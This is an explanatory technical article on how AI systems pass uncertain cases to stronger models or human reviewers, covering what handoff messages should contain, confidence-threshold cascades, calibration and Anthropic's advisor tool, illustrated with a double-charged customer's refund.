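# Context transfer when AI systems defer uncertain cases to stronger models or human reviewers

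## What happens when an AI system passes a case on

Deferral, also called escalation, means passing a case, or a question about it, to a stronger model or a person instead of settling it alone. Companies build AI systems this way because a cheap model can handle most customer chats, coding tasks or factual questions, and the rest can go to a larger model or a member of staff, either of which costs more. The model that passes a case on is the sender, the model or person that gets it is the receiver, and the moment the case moves between them is the handoff.

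Suppose a shop charges a customer's card twice for one order. She complains to the shop's AI assistant, which looks up her account and finds that the shop has already issued one refund. The money hasn't arrived, and she adds that her bank will accept a dispute only until Friday. The assistant is unsure what to do, so it passes the case to a human colleague with the summary "wants a refund". The summary is accurate but almost useless, because a colleague who acts on it may well send a second refund or leave the request in a queue until Monday. The earlier refund and the Friday deadline were in the record, which is the complete log of what the parties said and did and what the assistant observed, but the assistant left them out of the handoff message, which is everything the receiver gets about the case.

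The designer of such a system has to decide when the sender defers, what it sends, who receives the case, and whether the receiver takes over or only advises.

### When to defer, and to whom

A deferral rule determines whether the sender keeps a case or passes it on. It is often a confidence threshold, such as "pass on anything below 0.7". Such a rule is easiest to trust when the sender is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The choice of threshold and its cost matter most in a cascade, a series of models (and sometimes people) ordered from cheap to expensive. Low confidence is only one reason to defer. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for work that people and agents share, also has categories for conflicting policies and for the limits of an agent's authority. For example, the shop's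 assistant might have the right answer but lack permission to act on it.

The choice of receiver depends on what that receiver will get to read. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats the two as one decision. For each case, the system picks the pair of expert and information source with the lowest total of expected loss and fees. An expert who is the worse choice without extra information can become the better one if the information reduces the expected loss by more than its fee plus the original difference between the experts. In the shop, a junior clerk with the payment log may be a better choice than a senior clerk without it.

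### Takeover and consultation

An AI system can pass a case on as a takeover, in which the receiver finishes the case, or as a consultation, in which the receiver gives advice and the sender finishes. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes the two by which agent owns the reply to the user. Control can move to a specialist agent, such as one for refunds, or a manager agent can call the specialist for a bounded piece of work and remain responsible for the reply.

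*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* gives an example of each. In the first, a support agent finds that a customer has two active orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent asks a human one question, with a fixed set of answers and a default in case nobody replies in time, and then completes the task itself. In the second, a human operator at the end of a shift hands a colleague the whole job, along with its current status, the next action, any blockers and the policy constraints in force.

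A consultation can share more context than that. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies when a working model should consult a stronger one. The stronger model, or advisor, reads the task specification and the full record, but it cannot run tools or submit an answer. The working model may follow, adapt or ignore the advice.

After a takeover, a fact left out of the message is lost unless the receiver finds it. After a consultation, the assistant still has its own record, so if the colleague replies "refund her", it can notice that one refund has already gone out. Whether it will notice is less clear, because it was unsure enough to defer the case.

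### From the bare question to the full record

Handoff messages run, roughly from least to most, as follows.

| Handoff message | In the double-charge case |
|---|---|
| The bare question | "Should we refund this customer?" |
| The question with the sender's answer | The same question, plus "Probably yes, 65% confident" |
| A summary | "Wants a refund" |
| A structured form | Fields for the request, the charges, earlier refunds, the deadline and the reason for deferring |
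| The full record | The whole chat and the result of every lookup |
| The record with access to the original sources | The same log, plus the payment system and a way to reach the customer |

The order is only rough, since a form with a field for earlier refunds is more useful than three paragraphs of summary that never mention them. The sender's answer is an unusual addition because it can contribute an opinion without any of the facts behind it. It also risks anchoring, the tendency of an earlier answer to sway someone who should judge the case afresh.

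*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) specifies a fairly demanding handoff with five parts: the original goal word for word, a summary of progress that includes failed attempts, the reason for escalating with its evidence, the saved state of the work, and next steps clearly labelled as suggestions. Copying the goal word for word seems wise, since every restatement in new words or a new format is a chance to drop something. The handoff in *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) goes further, giving a human operator the full chat history, any partial results, and a readable account of what the agent was attempting and what triggered the handoff.

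Products differ in what they pass on. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three examples: Microsoft Copilot Studio can pass the conversation history and relevant variables to a human representative, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the complete history in the email thread. The paper finds no evidence for any of them that the person receiving the case understood it.

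According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a software agent that takes over from another sees the entire previous conversation by default. A developer can have the first agent give a reason for the handoff, or can filter the history. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. That filter would be a bad choice for the shop, because the lookup that found the earlier refund was a tool call.

### The data-processing inequality

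How much can a thin message cost? Information theory has an old result that gives part of the answer. Let $Y$ be the right action in a case, $E$ the evidence the sender holds, and $M$ the message the sender makes from $E$. As long as $M$ depends on $Y$ only through $E$,

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;E).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the receiver sees only $M$, it can learn no more about the truth from $M$ than it could from $E$. Summarising or reformatting the evidence can preserve or lose information about the right action, but cannot add any.

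Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between language models and derive a version about error rates. Suppose a receiver has a method for deciding from $M$. Anyone who holds $E$ can produce the same message from it and apply the same method, with the same error rate. So the lowest error rate possible with $E$ is never higher than the lowest possible with $M$.

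Suppose that in 60% of the shop's double-charge complaints no refund has gone out, and the right action is to issue one. In the other 40% a refund is already on its way, and the right action is to trace it. The payment log separates the two kinds perfectly, so a receiver with the log can be right in every case. The assistant's summary is "charged twice, wants a refund" every time, so a receiver with only the summary can't tell them apart. However capable it is, the best it can do is always issue a refund, which is right 60% of the time. Choosing randomly between the two actions in proportion to their frequency would be right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$). In the units of the inequality, the log supplies about 0.97 bits about the right action and the summary supplies zero.

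Suppose the assistant now mentions the earlier refund in half of the cases that have one. The receiver can then trace the refund in those cases, which are 20% of the total, and issue one in all the rest. It is right in 60% + 20% = 80% of cases. If the assistant always mentions the refund, the highest possible accuracy returns to 100%, and the message is still one sentence long. The errors here come from leaving out the fact that determines the right action, not from the message's length.

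Passing on only a confidence estimate can lose all the relevant information in the same way. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent alone can only report a 50% chance of a match, whatever it saw. Combining their estimates still gives 50%, whereas combining the connector types shows whether they match. In a larger version of the task, which also involved checking capacity and temperature, pooled estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Two of the three models had reported their probabilities exactly, so poor estimates can't explain the gap for them.

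Estimates worked better in another of Chu and Shen's tasks, where three agents each held a noisy sensor reading about the same machine, and the readings were independent of one another once the machine's state was fixed. Properly pooling the agents' probabilities recovered exactly what the full evidence would have given. Estimates fall short when facts matter only in combination. Chu and Shen also calculated the theoretical loss for nine settings of a third task, and the penalty they measured for the larger of their two Qwen models came within 0.020 nats of it each time (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Because these are synthetic cases with known answers, they are good evidence that the mechanism is real but little evidence of how often it causes problems in practice.

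### Where the bound stops

The inequality bounds information, not skill. An assistant that has the whole payment log but misapplies the refund policy half the time is right in 50% of cases, and a clerk with only the useless summary beats it by always issuing a refund. The clerk would do better still with the log. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of help that can improve a decision. A critic may spot a capacity violation in a proposed schedule without opening another record, while a specialist may bring in new information by retrieving a provider that the plan had omitted.

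Mutual information also doesn't account for limits on a reader's computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decryption adds no mutual information, but it makes the messages usable, so the data processing inequality fails for readers with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the classical theory.

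A long record can be a mild case of the same problem for a language model. Tran and Kiela accept this. Their guarantee assumes that the model uses its context perfectly, and a well-made message may work better once the model uses a long context badly enough. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, found such a case in a bookkeeping task. On ledgers of 20 transactions, a series of fresh agents working from short notes reached the right final balance 64% of the time, compared with 49% for one agent that kept its whole history.

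Summarising a case helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the evidence doesn't support it as a rule either. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a small model no message, the sender's raw context, or a short message from a larger model, and checked its next step. On a test about finding the relevant code, accuracy was 63% with no message, 29% with the raw context and 78% with the short message. On a test of tool use, it was 89%, 90% and 65%, though that test covered only 72 steps. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied stronger coding agents that took over from weaker ones. The stronger model made up less of the quality gap between the two when it inherited the weaker one's full record than when it inherited only the edited files. It made up 47% against 64% in one model family, and 36% against 84% in another.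 The full record contained everything the model needed, but also a good deal that seems to have hindered it.

A second way past the bound is for the receiver to look beyond the message. Reopening the record restores the limit set by the sender's evidence. Asking the customer can raise that limit because her answer is new evidence. She may know, for example, that the money arrived this morning. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) points out that without either option, the receiver cannot recover a rule that the summariser dropped.

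Asking also helps when the sender can't tell which facts the receiver will need. In another experiment by Chu and Shen, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered. With room for 64 tokens (word fragments), sending whatever entries fitted gave 74 right answers out of 100, and having the second agent ask for the entry first gave 100. Asking first no longer had an advantage when the researchers packed the table tightly enough to fit in full.

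### Lost detail and unsolved cases

A case can be solved even when the message passing it on leaves out details. In the 60/40 shop, the summary always omits the refund status, yet 60% of cases can still come out right. In the Friday case, the colleague may read "wants a refund", ask the customer what happened, learn about the deadline and sort everything out by Thursday. That would take ten extra minutes and make the customer tell her story twice, but the resolution rate, the share of cases that end with the problem solved, would still look perfect.

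Research on summaries also finds this kind of extra work. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that summaries drop, among other things, state that an agent then makes additional calls to recover. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examines customer service at Alibaba, where human workers took over chats that had gone beyond the AI's abilities. They matched the service quality of chats that people handled from the start, but needed more time. This result alone does not show how much of that time went to recovering lost context.

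The reasons for an answer can also be lost even when the answer is kept. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) had copies of a model debate factual claims. One form of debate kept 88% of the original accuracy, but a score for how well the evidence supported the reasoning fell by 43%. The paper is a single-author preprint whose claims are much broader than its experiments, and it tested debate rather than deferral. The result is still believable, because a true-or-false verdict is easier to preserve than the grounds for it. In the shop's case, losing those grounds would matter as soon as the bank asked when the refund went out.

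A receiving model can also make mistakes when it has all the evidence. When Chu and Shen delivered a table of 1,024 entries in full, the reading model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. When allowed eight times as much reasoning on the same prompt, it answered all 25. A longer message would not have helped. An evaluator could not have identified the cause from the score of 22 alone. That requires checking which facts reached the receiver and then running the same receiver with all the evidence.

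## A cascade that forwards only the question

In the simplest kind of cascade, the handoff message is just the original question. A small model answers first, and a program computes a confidence score for the answer. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the program discards it and sends the question to a large model. The large model never sees the first attempt, so it can't be anchored by a wrong answer or build on a partly correct one.

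Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. The small model answers 1869, the score is 0.95, and the user gets the answer at once. Another user asks which ship went through first, and the score is 0.4, so the large model gets that question word for word.

### From the reject option to FrugalGPT

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, point out that Chow's rule solves a special case of the cascade problem, in which whoever gets the rejected case is always right. Research on "learning to defer", which began around 2018, drops that assumption and trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

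Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied cascades to commercial language models, whose prices at the time differed by up to a factor of a hundred. Their system learns which models to use, in what order and with what thresholds. In one test, the task was to tell from a financial headline which way the gold price had moved. The system tried the cheap GPT-J first, then J1-Large, then GPT-4, and a much smaller model scored each answer for reliability. The system kept GPT-J's answer if the score was above 0.96 and J1-Large's if it was above 0.37. This cost 80% less than sending everything to GPT-4, and accuracy was 1.5% higher. A cascade can beat its best model because the models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong where a cheaper model was right. The paper's best-known figure, a saving of up to 98%, is its best case for matching GPT-4's accuracy.

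Under these two thresholds, a score of 0.5 would have led the cascade to accept J1-Large's answer but pass the question on after GPT-J's, so a threshold should be interpreted together with the model it applies to and the models that come after it.

### What a deferral is worth

Let $p_S(x)$ be the probability that the small model is right on question $x$, and $p_L(x)$ the same for the large model. Let $V$ be what a right answer is worth in money, compared with a wrong one, and let $c$ be the cost of calling the large model. By the time the cascade has to decide, it has already paid for the small model, so that cost plays no part in the decision. Keeping the answer is worth $V p_S(x)$ on average, and deferring is worth $V p_L(x) - c$. The cascade should therefore defer when

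$$V\,[\,p_L(x) - p_S(x)\,] > c .$$

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that no other rule does better for a given pair of models. Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so a real system has to estimate them or use a substitute. The usual substitute assumes that the large model is equally reliable on every question. Then $p_L$ is a constant, and the rule becomes an ordinary confidence threshold that defers when $p_S(x) < p_L - c/V$. If the large model is right 90% of the time, a call to it costs 20 units, and a right answer is worth 100 units, the threshold is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$.

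The cost and accuracy of the whole cascade follow from the deferral rate $d$, the share of questions that it passes on. With $c_S$ and $c_L$ as the costs of one call to each model,

$$\text{cost per question} = c_S + d\,c_L, \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-d)\,a_S + d\,a_L .$$

Here $a_S$ is the small model's accuracy on the questions it keeps, and $a_L$ is the large model's accuracy on the questions it receives. Both can differ greatly from the models' overall accuracies.

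Take 1,000 questions. The small model costs 1 unit per question and gets 800 right, while the large one costs 20 and gets 900 right. The cascade defers the 300 questions on which the small model is least confident. The small model is right on 644 of the 700 it keeps, and the large model is right on 234 of the 300 it receives. (These numbers are illustrative, like those of the double-charge case.)

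| System | Right answers out of 1,000 | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 800 | 1,000 |
| Large model alone | 900 | 20,000 |
| Cascade that defers 300 questions at random | 830 | 7,000 |
| Cascade that defers the 300 least confident | 878 | 7,000 |
| The same cascade with a poor handoff | 824 | 7,000 |

The cascade reaches 87.8% for about a third of the large model's price. The large model gets 234 of the 300 deferred questions right (78%), below its overall 90%, because these questions are harder. The small model would have got 156 of them right, so deferral adds 78 right answers for 6,000 units, or about 77 units each. Sending every question to the large model would add only 22 more, at about 590 units each.

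If a poor handoff cuts the large model to 180 right answers out of 300, the cascade's accuracy falls to 82.4%, and its gain over the small model alone shrinks from 78 right answers to 24. The total cost stays the same, so each extra right answer now costs 250 units. If a right answer is worth 100 units, the deferrals lose money. Forwarding 300 randomly chosen questions intact would have worked slightly better. If the large model got fewer than 156 of the 300 right, the cascade would be less accurate than the small model alone.

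### When low confidence misleads

Deferral under a confidence threshold depends only on $p_S$, but the value of deferring depends on the difference between $p_L$ and $p_S$. If the small model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and the large model has a 45% chance, deferring gains 5 percentage points. If the chances on a second question are 65% and 95%, deferring gains 30 points, even though the small model is more confident about this question. A threshold of 0.7 defers both. Lowering it to 0.5 to save money makes the choice worse, because the cascade then defers only the first question.

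Shared failures of this kind were common in at least one real test. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gave 257 programming tasks to a small coding model and a larger one from the same family. The small model failed 97 of them, and the larger model also failed 43 of those 97. Even a rule that perfectly predicted the small model's failures, but used no information about the larger model, would have deferred all 97 tasks and wasted money on those 43.

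Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold matches the ideal rule if ranking the questions by $p_S$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p_S - p_L$. They then constructed three situations in which the two orders differ, all with image classifiers:

- The large model was a specialist. It had seen every dog photograph in the training set but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. The confidence rule kept sending it non-dogs.
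- Some labels were random. In 10 or 25 of 100 classes, neither model could do better than chance, so deferring those images bought nothing.
- The test data differed from the training data. Classes that had been rare in training were as common as any other in the test, and the larger model coped with them better than the small one.

In each situation, a better rule came from training a tiny network to predict whether the large model would do better, using only the small model's output. But the network overfit in a version of the dog experiment where the specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures. With two ordinary generalists, it improved little on a plain threshold.

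### Where the confidence score comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment it produces, and the scores that take the least computation use those probabilities directly. A designer can also prompt the model for a numerical confidence rating, sample several answers and measure how much they agree, or train a separate scorer, as Chen and colleagues did.

A good score must be calibrated, and it must also discriminate, which means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one get 1. If the small model in the 1,000-question example reported 80% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its score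 wouldn't help in choosing which 300 questions to defer.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared confidence scores for models that predict which of two texts people would prefer. On a set of chat answers, GPT-4-turbo's word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.642 and missed the true accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave a similar calibration error and a lower AUROC of 0.550. For the small Mistral-7B, word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.457, which is worse than guessing.

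The paper's own method, Simulated Annotators, shows the judge a few choices made by one human annotator and asks it to predict that person's next choice. It repeats this for several annotators and averages the predicted probabilities. AUROC rose to 0.723 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.632 for Mistral-7B, and calibration error fell to 9.5 and 7.5 points. But simulating five annotators takes five calls. In one of the paper's tests, the cascade with five annotators cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case, while a cascade with one cost 0.66 times as much. The extra annotators raised the share of cases the cascade could decide from 60.9% to 63.2%, which seems poor value.

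*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested nine deferral scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and found that none was best on all five. Five of the scores were computed directly from word probabilities, and four came from simple trained predictors. In cascades of up to two models, a predictor trained on the benefit of deferring, similar to the approach of Jitkrittum and colleagues, gave the largest gain on three benchmarks. An untrained average over word probabilities gave the largest gain on the other two.

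### Setting the threshold

Keeping every answer with a score of at least 0.9 ensures 90% accuracy on the kept answers only if the score is calibrated. When Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's judgements of summaries, the kept answers reached the 90% target in just 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

A second approach is to pick the lowest threshold that meets the target on a sample of labelled cases. This did little better, at 47.5%. A threshold that only just meets the target on the sample may have done so by luck, so it will often fail on new cases.

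Jung and colleagues allow for that luck. Their procedure starts with a threshold of 0.999, which almost no case reaches, and lowers it step by step on a calibration set of about 500 cases with known human answers. At each step it counts the cases that pass and the errors among them, and computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. It stops at the last threshold before the bound exceeds the error rate $\alpha$ that the user will accept. The resulting threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

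$$P(\text{agrees with humans} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk, also chosen by the user, of drawing a misleading calibration set.

The bound is higher than the observed error rate, especially on small samples. Suppose 100 calibration cases pass a threshold and 8 of them are wrong. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the true error rate is about 13%, so the threshold fails a 10% target. If 1,000 cases pass and 80 are wrong, the observed error rate is the same, but the bound is about 9% and the threshold meets the target.

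For a cascade, the procedure sets the first model's threshold, then sets the second's using only the calibration cases that the first model passed on. Each model gets an equal share of $\delta$, so the chance that any threshold is too lax stays below $\delta$. Calibrating the second model on deferred cases is the right choice because those are the cases it will receive. In the 1,000-question example, the large model was 90% accurate overall but only 78% accurate on the deferred questions.

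On the summaries, a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the 90% target in 90.8% of the splits, as the theory predicts for $\delta = 0.1$. It did so by deciding only 55.7% of the cases. When the last model's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict, and the guarantee doesn't cover the case. Someone still has to settle these cases, which seem to be hard for people too. In a separate test on chat answers, human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on cases where the cascade had abstained, compared with 90.2% on the others.

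The proof also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by evaluating different chatbots in calibration and test, and the target was still met in more than 90% of runs. They did not test a change in what the receiving model reads, which would also violate the assumption.

### Whether more than two levels pay

If one deferral saves money, a longer cascade might save more. Chen and colleagues used three models but didn't compare them with the best possible pair. Bouchard made that comparison with a pool of eight models, using a search to choose the models and thresholds for 500 budgets. In each of 50 random splits, half the questions were used for the search and the other half for the test.

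Cascades of up to two models beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the score. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points. Some of the longer cascades did much worse than the pairs because their extra thresholds overfitted the first half of the data. But overfitting doesn't fully explain why longer cascades helped so little. When Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting couldn't lower their scores, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

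Bouchard's analysis suggests that the main obstacle is difficulty that the models share. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ be the two models' overall accuracies. Let $A_S$ be the AUROC with which the small model's score separates its own right and wrong answers, and $A_L$ the AUROC with which the same score separates the large model's. Averaged over all deferral rates, the advantage of using the score over deferring at random is

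$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(A_S-\tfrac12\right) - \pi_L(1-\pi_L)\left(A_L-\tfrac12\right).$$

With the accuracies from the 1,000-question example, 80% and 90%, and a score with $A_S = 0.8$, the first term is 4.8 percentage points. If the score carries no information about the large model's errors, $A_L$ is 0.5 and the cascade keeps all 4.8 points. If the score predicts the large model's errors as well as the small model's, $A_L$ is also 0.8 and the cascade keeps only 2.1 points, because the score mostly finds questions that are hard for both models, and deferring those achieves little.

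Bouchard checked this with simulated scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's correctness, a third model added between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected shared difficulty, even with the same AUROC. Real scores are weaker, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 for the first model.

The thresholds in a longer cascade are best set when spending one more unit of money would improve accuracy equally at every level. If spending another 1,000 units would add ten right answers at the first handoff but only four at the second, the cascade should defer more at the first and less at the second.

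This is a single-author study with one pool of models, and it scores answers only as right or wrong. It averages results over budgets, so a third model may still help at a particular budget. Even so, two levels look like the sensible default.

### Escalating in the middle of an answer

An ordinary cascade lets the small model finish its answer even when the attempt is going badly from the start. Shaikh proposes watching the word probabilities as the small model writes, keeping a running estimate of its chance of success, and stopping as soon as deferral looks better.

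The threshold is the earlier one with an extra term. If the answer takes $T$ steps and each step costs $k$, then at step $t$ the model should defer when its estimated chance of success is below

$$p_L - \frac{c}{V} + \frac{(T-t)\,k}{V}.$$

The last term is the cost of finishing the answer, which deferring avoids. This term falls to zero by the end of the answer, leaving the ordinary cascade threshold.

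This formula assumes that a question must be deferred now or never, so it defers too soon. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model succeeded on 60% of questions, but the threshold at the first step was 0.828, so the formula deferred 62% of questions after one step. A policy that also counted the value of waiting for more evidence deferred 40% of questions and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the formula. The ranking of the two policies is more informative than their accuracies, because the simulated large model was equally reliable on easy and hard questions.

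The accuracy of the estimate matters more than refining the rule. Shaikh proves that at the formula's threshold, errors in the estimated probability cause a loss of at most $V$ times their average size. If a right answer is worth 100 units and the estimate is off by 0.05 on average, the loss is at most 5 units per question. The damaging errors are wrong answers that look confident. When Shaikh disguised 30% of the simulated failures as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also deferred less often, though it should have deferred more.

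The test on real models used the 257 programming tasks mentioned above and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. The running estimate was no better than chance at the start of an answer and reached an AUROC of 0.76 by the end. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system deferred 37% of the tasks, on average after the small model had generated 29% of its answer. It solved 74.7% of the tasks while generating 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone. A cascade that waited for complete answers needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach 75.0%.

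That comparison counts a token from the large model the same as one from the small model, although the large model has almost five times as many parameters. Stopping early saves only small-model tokens, so the saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens. The test also covered only one pair of models and one benchmark, and it used a fixed threshold rather than the better policy from the simulation.

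Shaikh's experiment also didn't test a richer handoff. The design passes on the unfinished reasoning, the results of any tool calls and the evidence gathered so far, all as text, because one model can't read another's internal state. In the experiment, however, the large model attempted every task once on its own, and Shaikh used that attempt wherever the small model had deferred, so the large model effectively received only the question. It is unknown whether the small model's unfinished work would have helped or hurt. Ganz and colleagues give a reason for caution, since the coding agents they studied did worse with a weaker agent's full record than with its edited files.

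### Passing strategies back to the small model

Most cascades don't reuse the large model's work. If fifty users ask variations of one difficult question, the large model may solve it fifty times. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Inter-Cascade, which also passes information from the large model back to the small one. When the large model answers a deferred question, it also writes a strategy, a general method for solving problems of that kind. The system stores the question, answer and strategy. When a new question arrives, the system finds the two most similar stored questions and gives their strategies to the small model before it tries to answer.

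Wu and colleagues compared this with the cascade of Jung and colleagues, using two models that are now old, GPT-3.5-turbo as the small model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the large one. The first three benchmarks below consist of mathematics problems, with many variations on the same problem, while the questions about NASA's history have no variants.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary cascade | Accuracy, Inter-Cascade | Questions sent to the large model, ordinary | Questions sent to the large model, Inter-Cascade |
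|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 66.0% | 70.4% | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| GSM-Plus | 52.8% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 32.4% |
| MetaMath | 65.2% | 71.6% | 49.3% | 23.7% |
| NASA history | 71.9% | 72.6% | 26.7% | 22.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the small model, whose own accuracy on GSM-Symbolic rose from 15% to 48%. The strategies more than doubled the number of tokens it used, but those tokens were cheap, and the total cost fell by about half on GSM-Symbolic and MetaMath, by 30% on GSM-Plus and by 16% on the NASA questions.

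The small model's performance depended heavily on what the system passed back to it. When Wu and colleagues supplied the similar questions and answers without the strategies, the small model's accuracy on the NASA questions dropped from 65% to 28%, and the share sent to the large model rose to 65%. Overall accuracy went up by two points, but only because the large model was answering most of the questions. Randomly chosen strategies were also worse than well-matched ones on all four benchmarks. So the small model benefited from a general method suited to the problem, and answered examples without the method could lower its accuracy.

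The baseline was weak, though. On GSM-Symbolic, the settings guaranteed only that, with a probability of at least 40%, the small model's accepted answers would be right at least 40% of the time, which few businesses would accept. On three of the four benchmarks, the improved cascade was still clearly less accurate than the large model alone, which scored 79.7% on MetaMath. Mistakes can also spread, because a wrong strategy goes into the store and may shape later answers. On MetaMath and the NASA questions, the large model had no confidence threshold, so nothing filtered its strategies.

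### When the question needs its conversation

When a question is self-contained, forwarding it gives the large model everything the small one had, so none of the large model's mistakes come from lost context. This was true of all the experiments in this section, because they used headlines, exam questions, complete programming tasks or pairs of texts to compare. One dataset used by Chen and colleagues, CoQA, did come from conversations about a passage, but they recast it as direct questions before testing. The savings in these experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a cascade would perform when it has to pass on the seventh message of a chat.

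In the double-charge case, that message might be "Can you do it before Friday?" The small model has the whole chat, which shows that "it" means the refund. A large model that receives only this line can't determine what "it" refers to. The confidence score doesn't reflect this missing context, because it measures the small model's certainty given the full conversation.

The deferral rule still applies, but $p_L$ must now be the large model's accuracy with the message it actually receives. That accuracy was 60% with the poor handoff in the 1,000-question example. If the designer treats it as a constant, as before, the threshold drops from 0.7 to $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. A designer who had tested the large model on complete questions would leave the threshold at 0.7. The cascade would then defer a question on which the small model is 50% sure, spending 20 units for an expected gain of 10.

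Forwarding the earlier messages too, as Anthropic's advisor tool does by sending the whole transcript, can restore the accuracy but raises the cost. If a long chat triples the price of a call to 60 units, the threshold becomes $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, and only the most doubtful cases are worth sending. Human experts reviewing deferred cases also have limited time to read. A cheaper option is to rewrite the last message as a complete question, such as "Can the shop refund a customer it charged twice before her bank's deadline on Friday?" A large model could answer this short, clear question, but the small model has to write it, and this version leaves out the earlier refund.

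## Anthropic's advisor tool, which sends the whole transcript

When the small model rewrote the customer's question, it left out the earlier refund because it had to choose what to write. Anthropic's advisor tool removes that choice by sending the whole transcript. A cheaper model, the executor, works through a task and decides when to consult a stronger model, the advisor. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced the tool to developers in April 2026.

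### How a consultation works

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and can consult Claude Opus 5. It has looked up the customer's account, found the first refund and read her message about the bank's deadline. It then calls the advisor as it would call a search tool. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the input to this call is always empty. Even if the assistant wrote a question or summary there, the advisor would not receive it.

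Anthropic's server builds the handoff message. It copies the executor's full transcript, which contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The advisor reads this as quoted material, under separate instructions from Anthropic, and writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The server discards the advisor's thinking and adds only the advice to the executor's context. The executor then continues from where it stopped. The whole exchange takes place within a single request from the developer's program.

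In the double-charge case, the advice might be to trace the first refund before issuing another, and to send the customer written proof of the refund before Friday. The assistant would have to do the tracing, because the advisor has no tools.

The shop may not be able to read this advice. Opus 4.8 returns plain text when it acts as the advisor, but Opus 5 returns encrypted text that only Anthropic's server can decrypt. With Opus 5, the shop's log would show the consultation but not the advice, which is awkward if the refund later goes wrong.

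### What the transcript can't supply

The assistant doesn't write the message, so it can't leave out the earlier refund or shrink the message to "wants a refund", but it can still add to what the advisor reads. Anthropic suggests that when an executor's findings contradict the advice, it should consult the advisor again and ask which constraint settles the matter. The call takes no input, so the executor has to put the question in its ordinary text, which the advisor reads alongside the evidence.

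The transcript doesn't include facts that the executor never looked up. If the assistant hadn't opened the payment log, the transcript wouldn't mention the first refund, and the advisor would have no way to check. It could tell the assistant to look, but only if it noticed the gap. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the message loses none of the sender's evidence, but the advisor can't gather any more.

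The transcript contains only what the developer's program sends to Anthropic. If the program has replaced early messages with a summary to save space, the advisor gets the summary instead of those messages.

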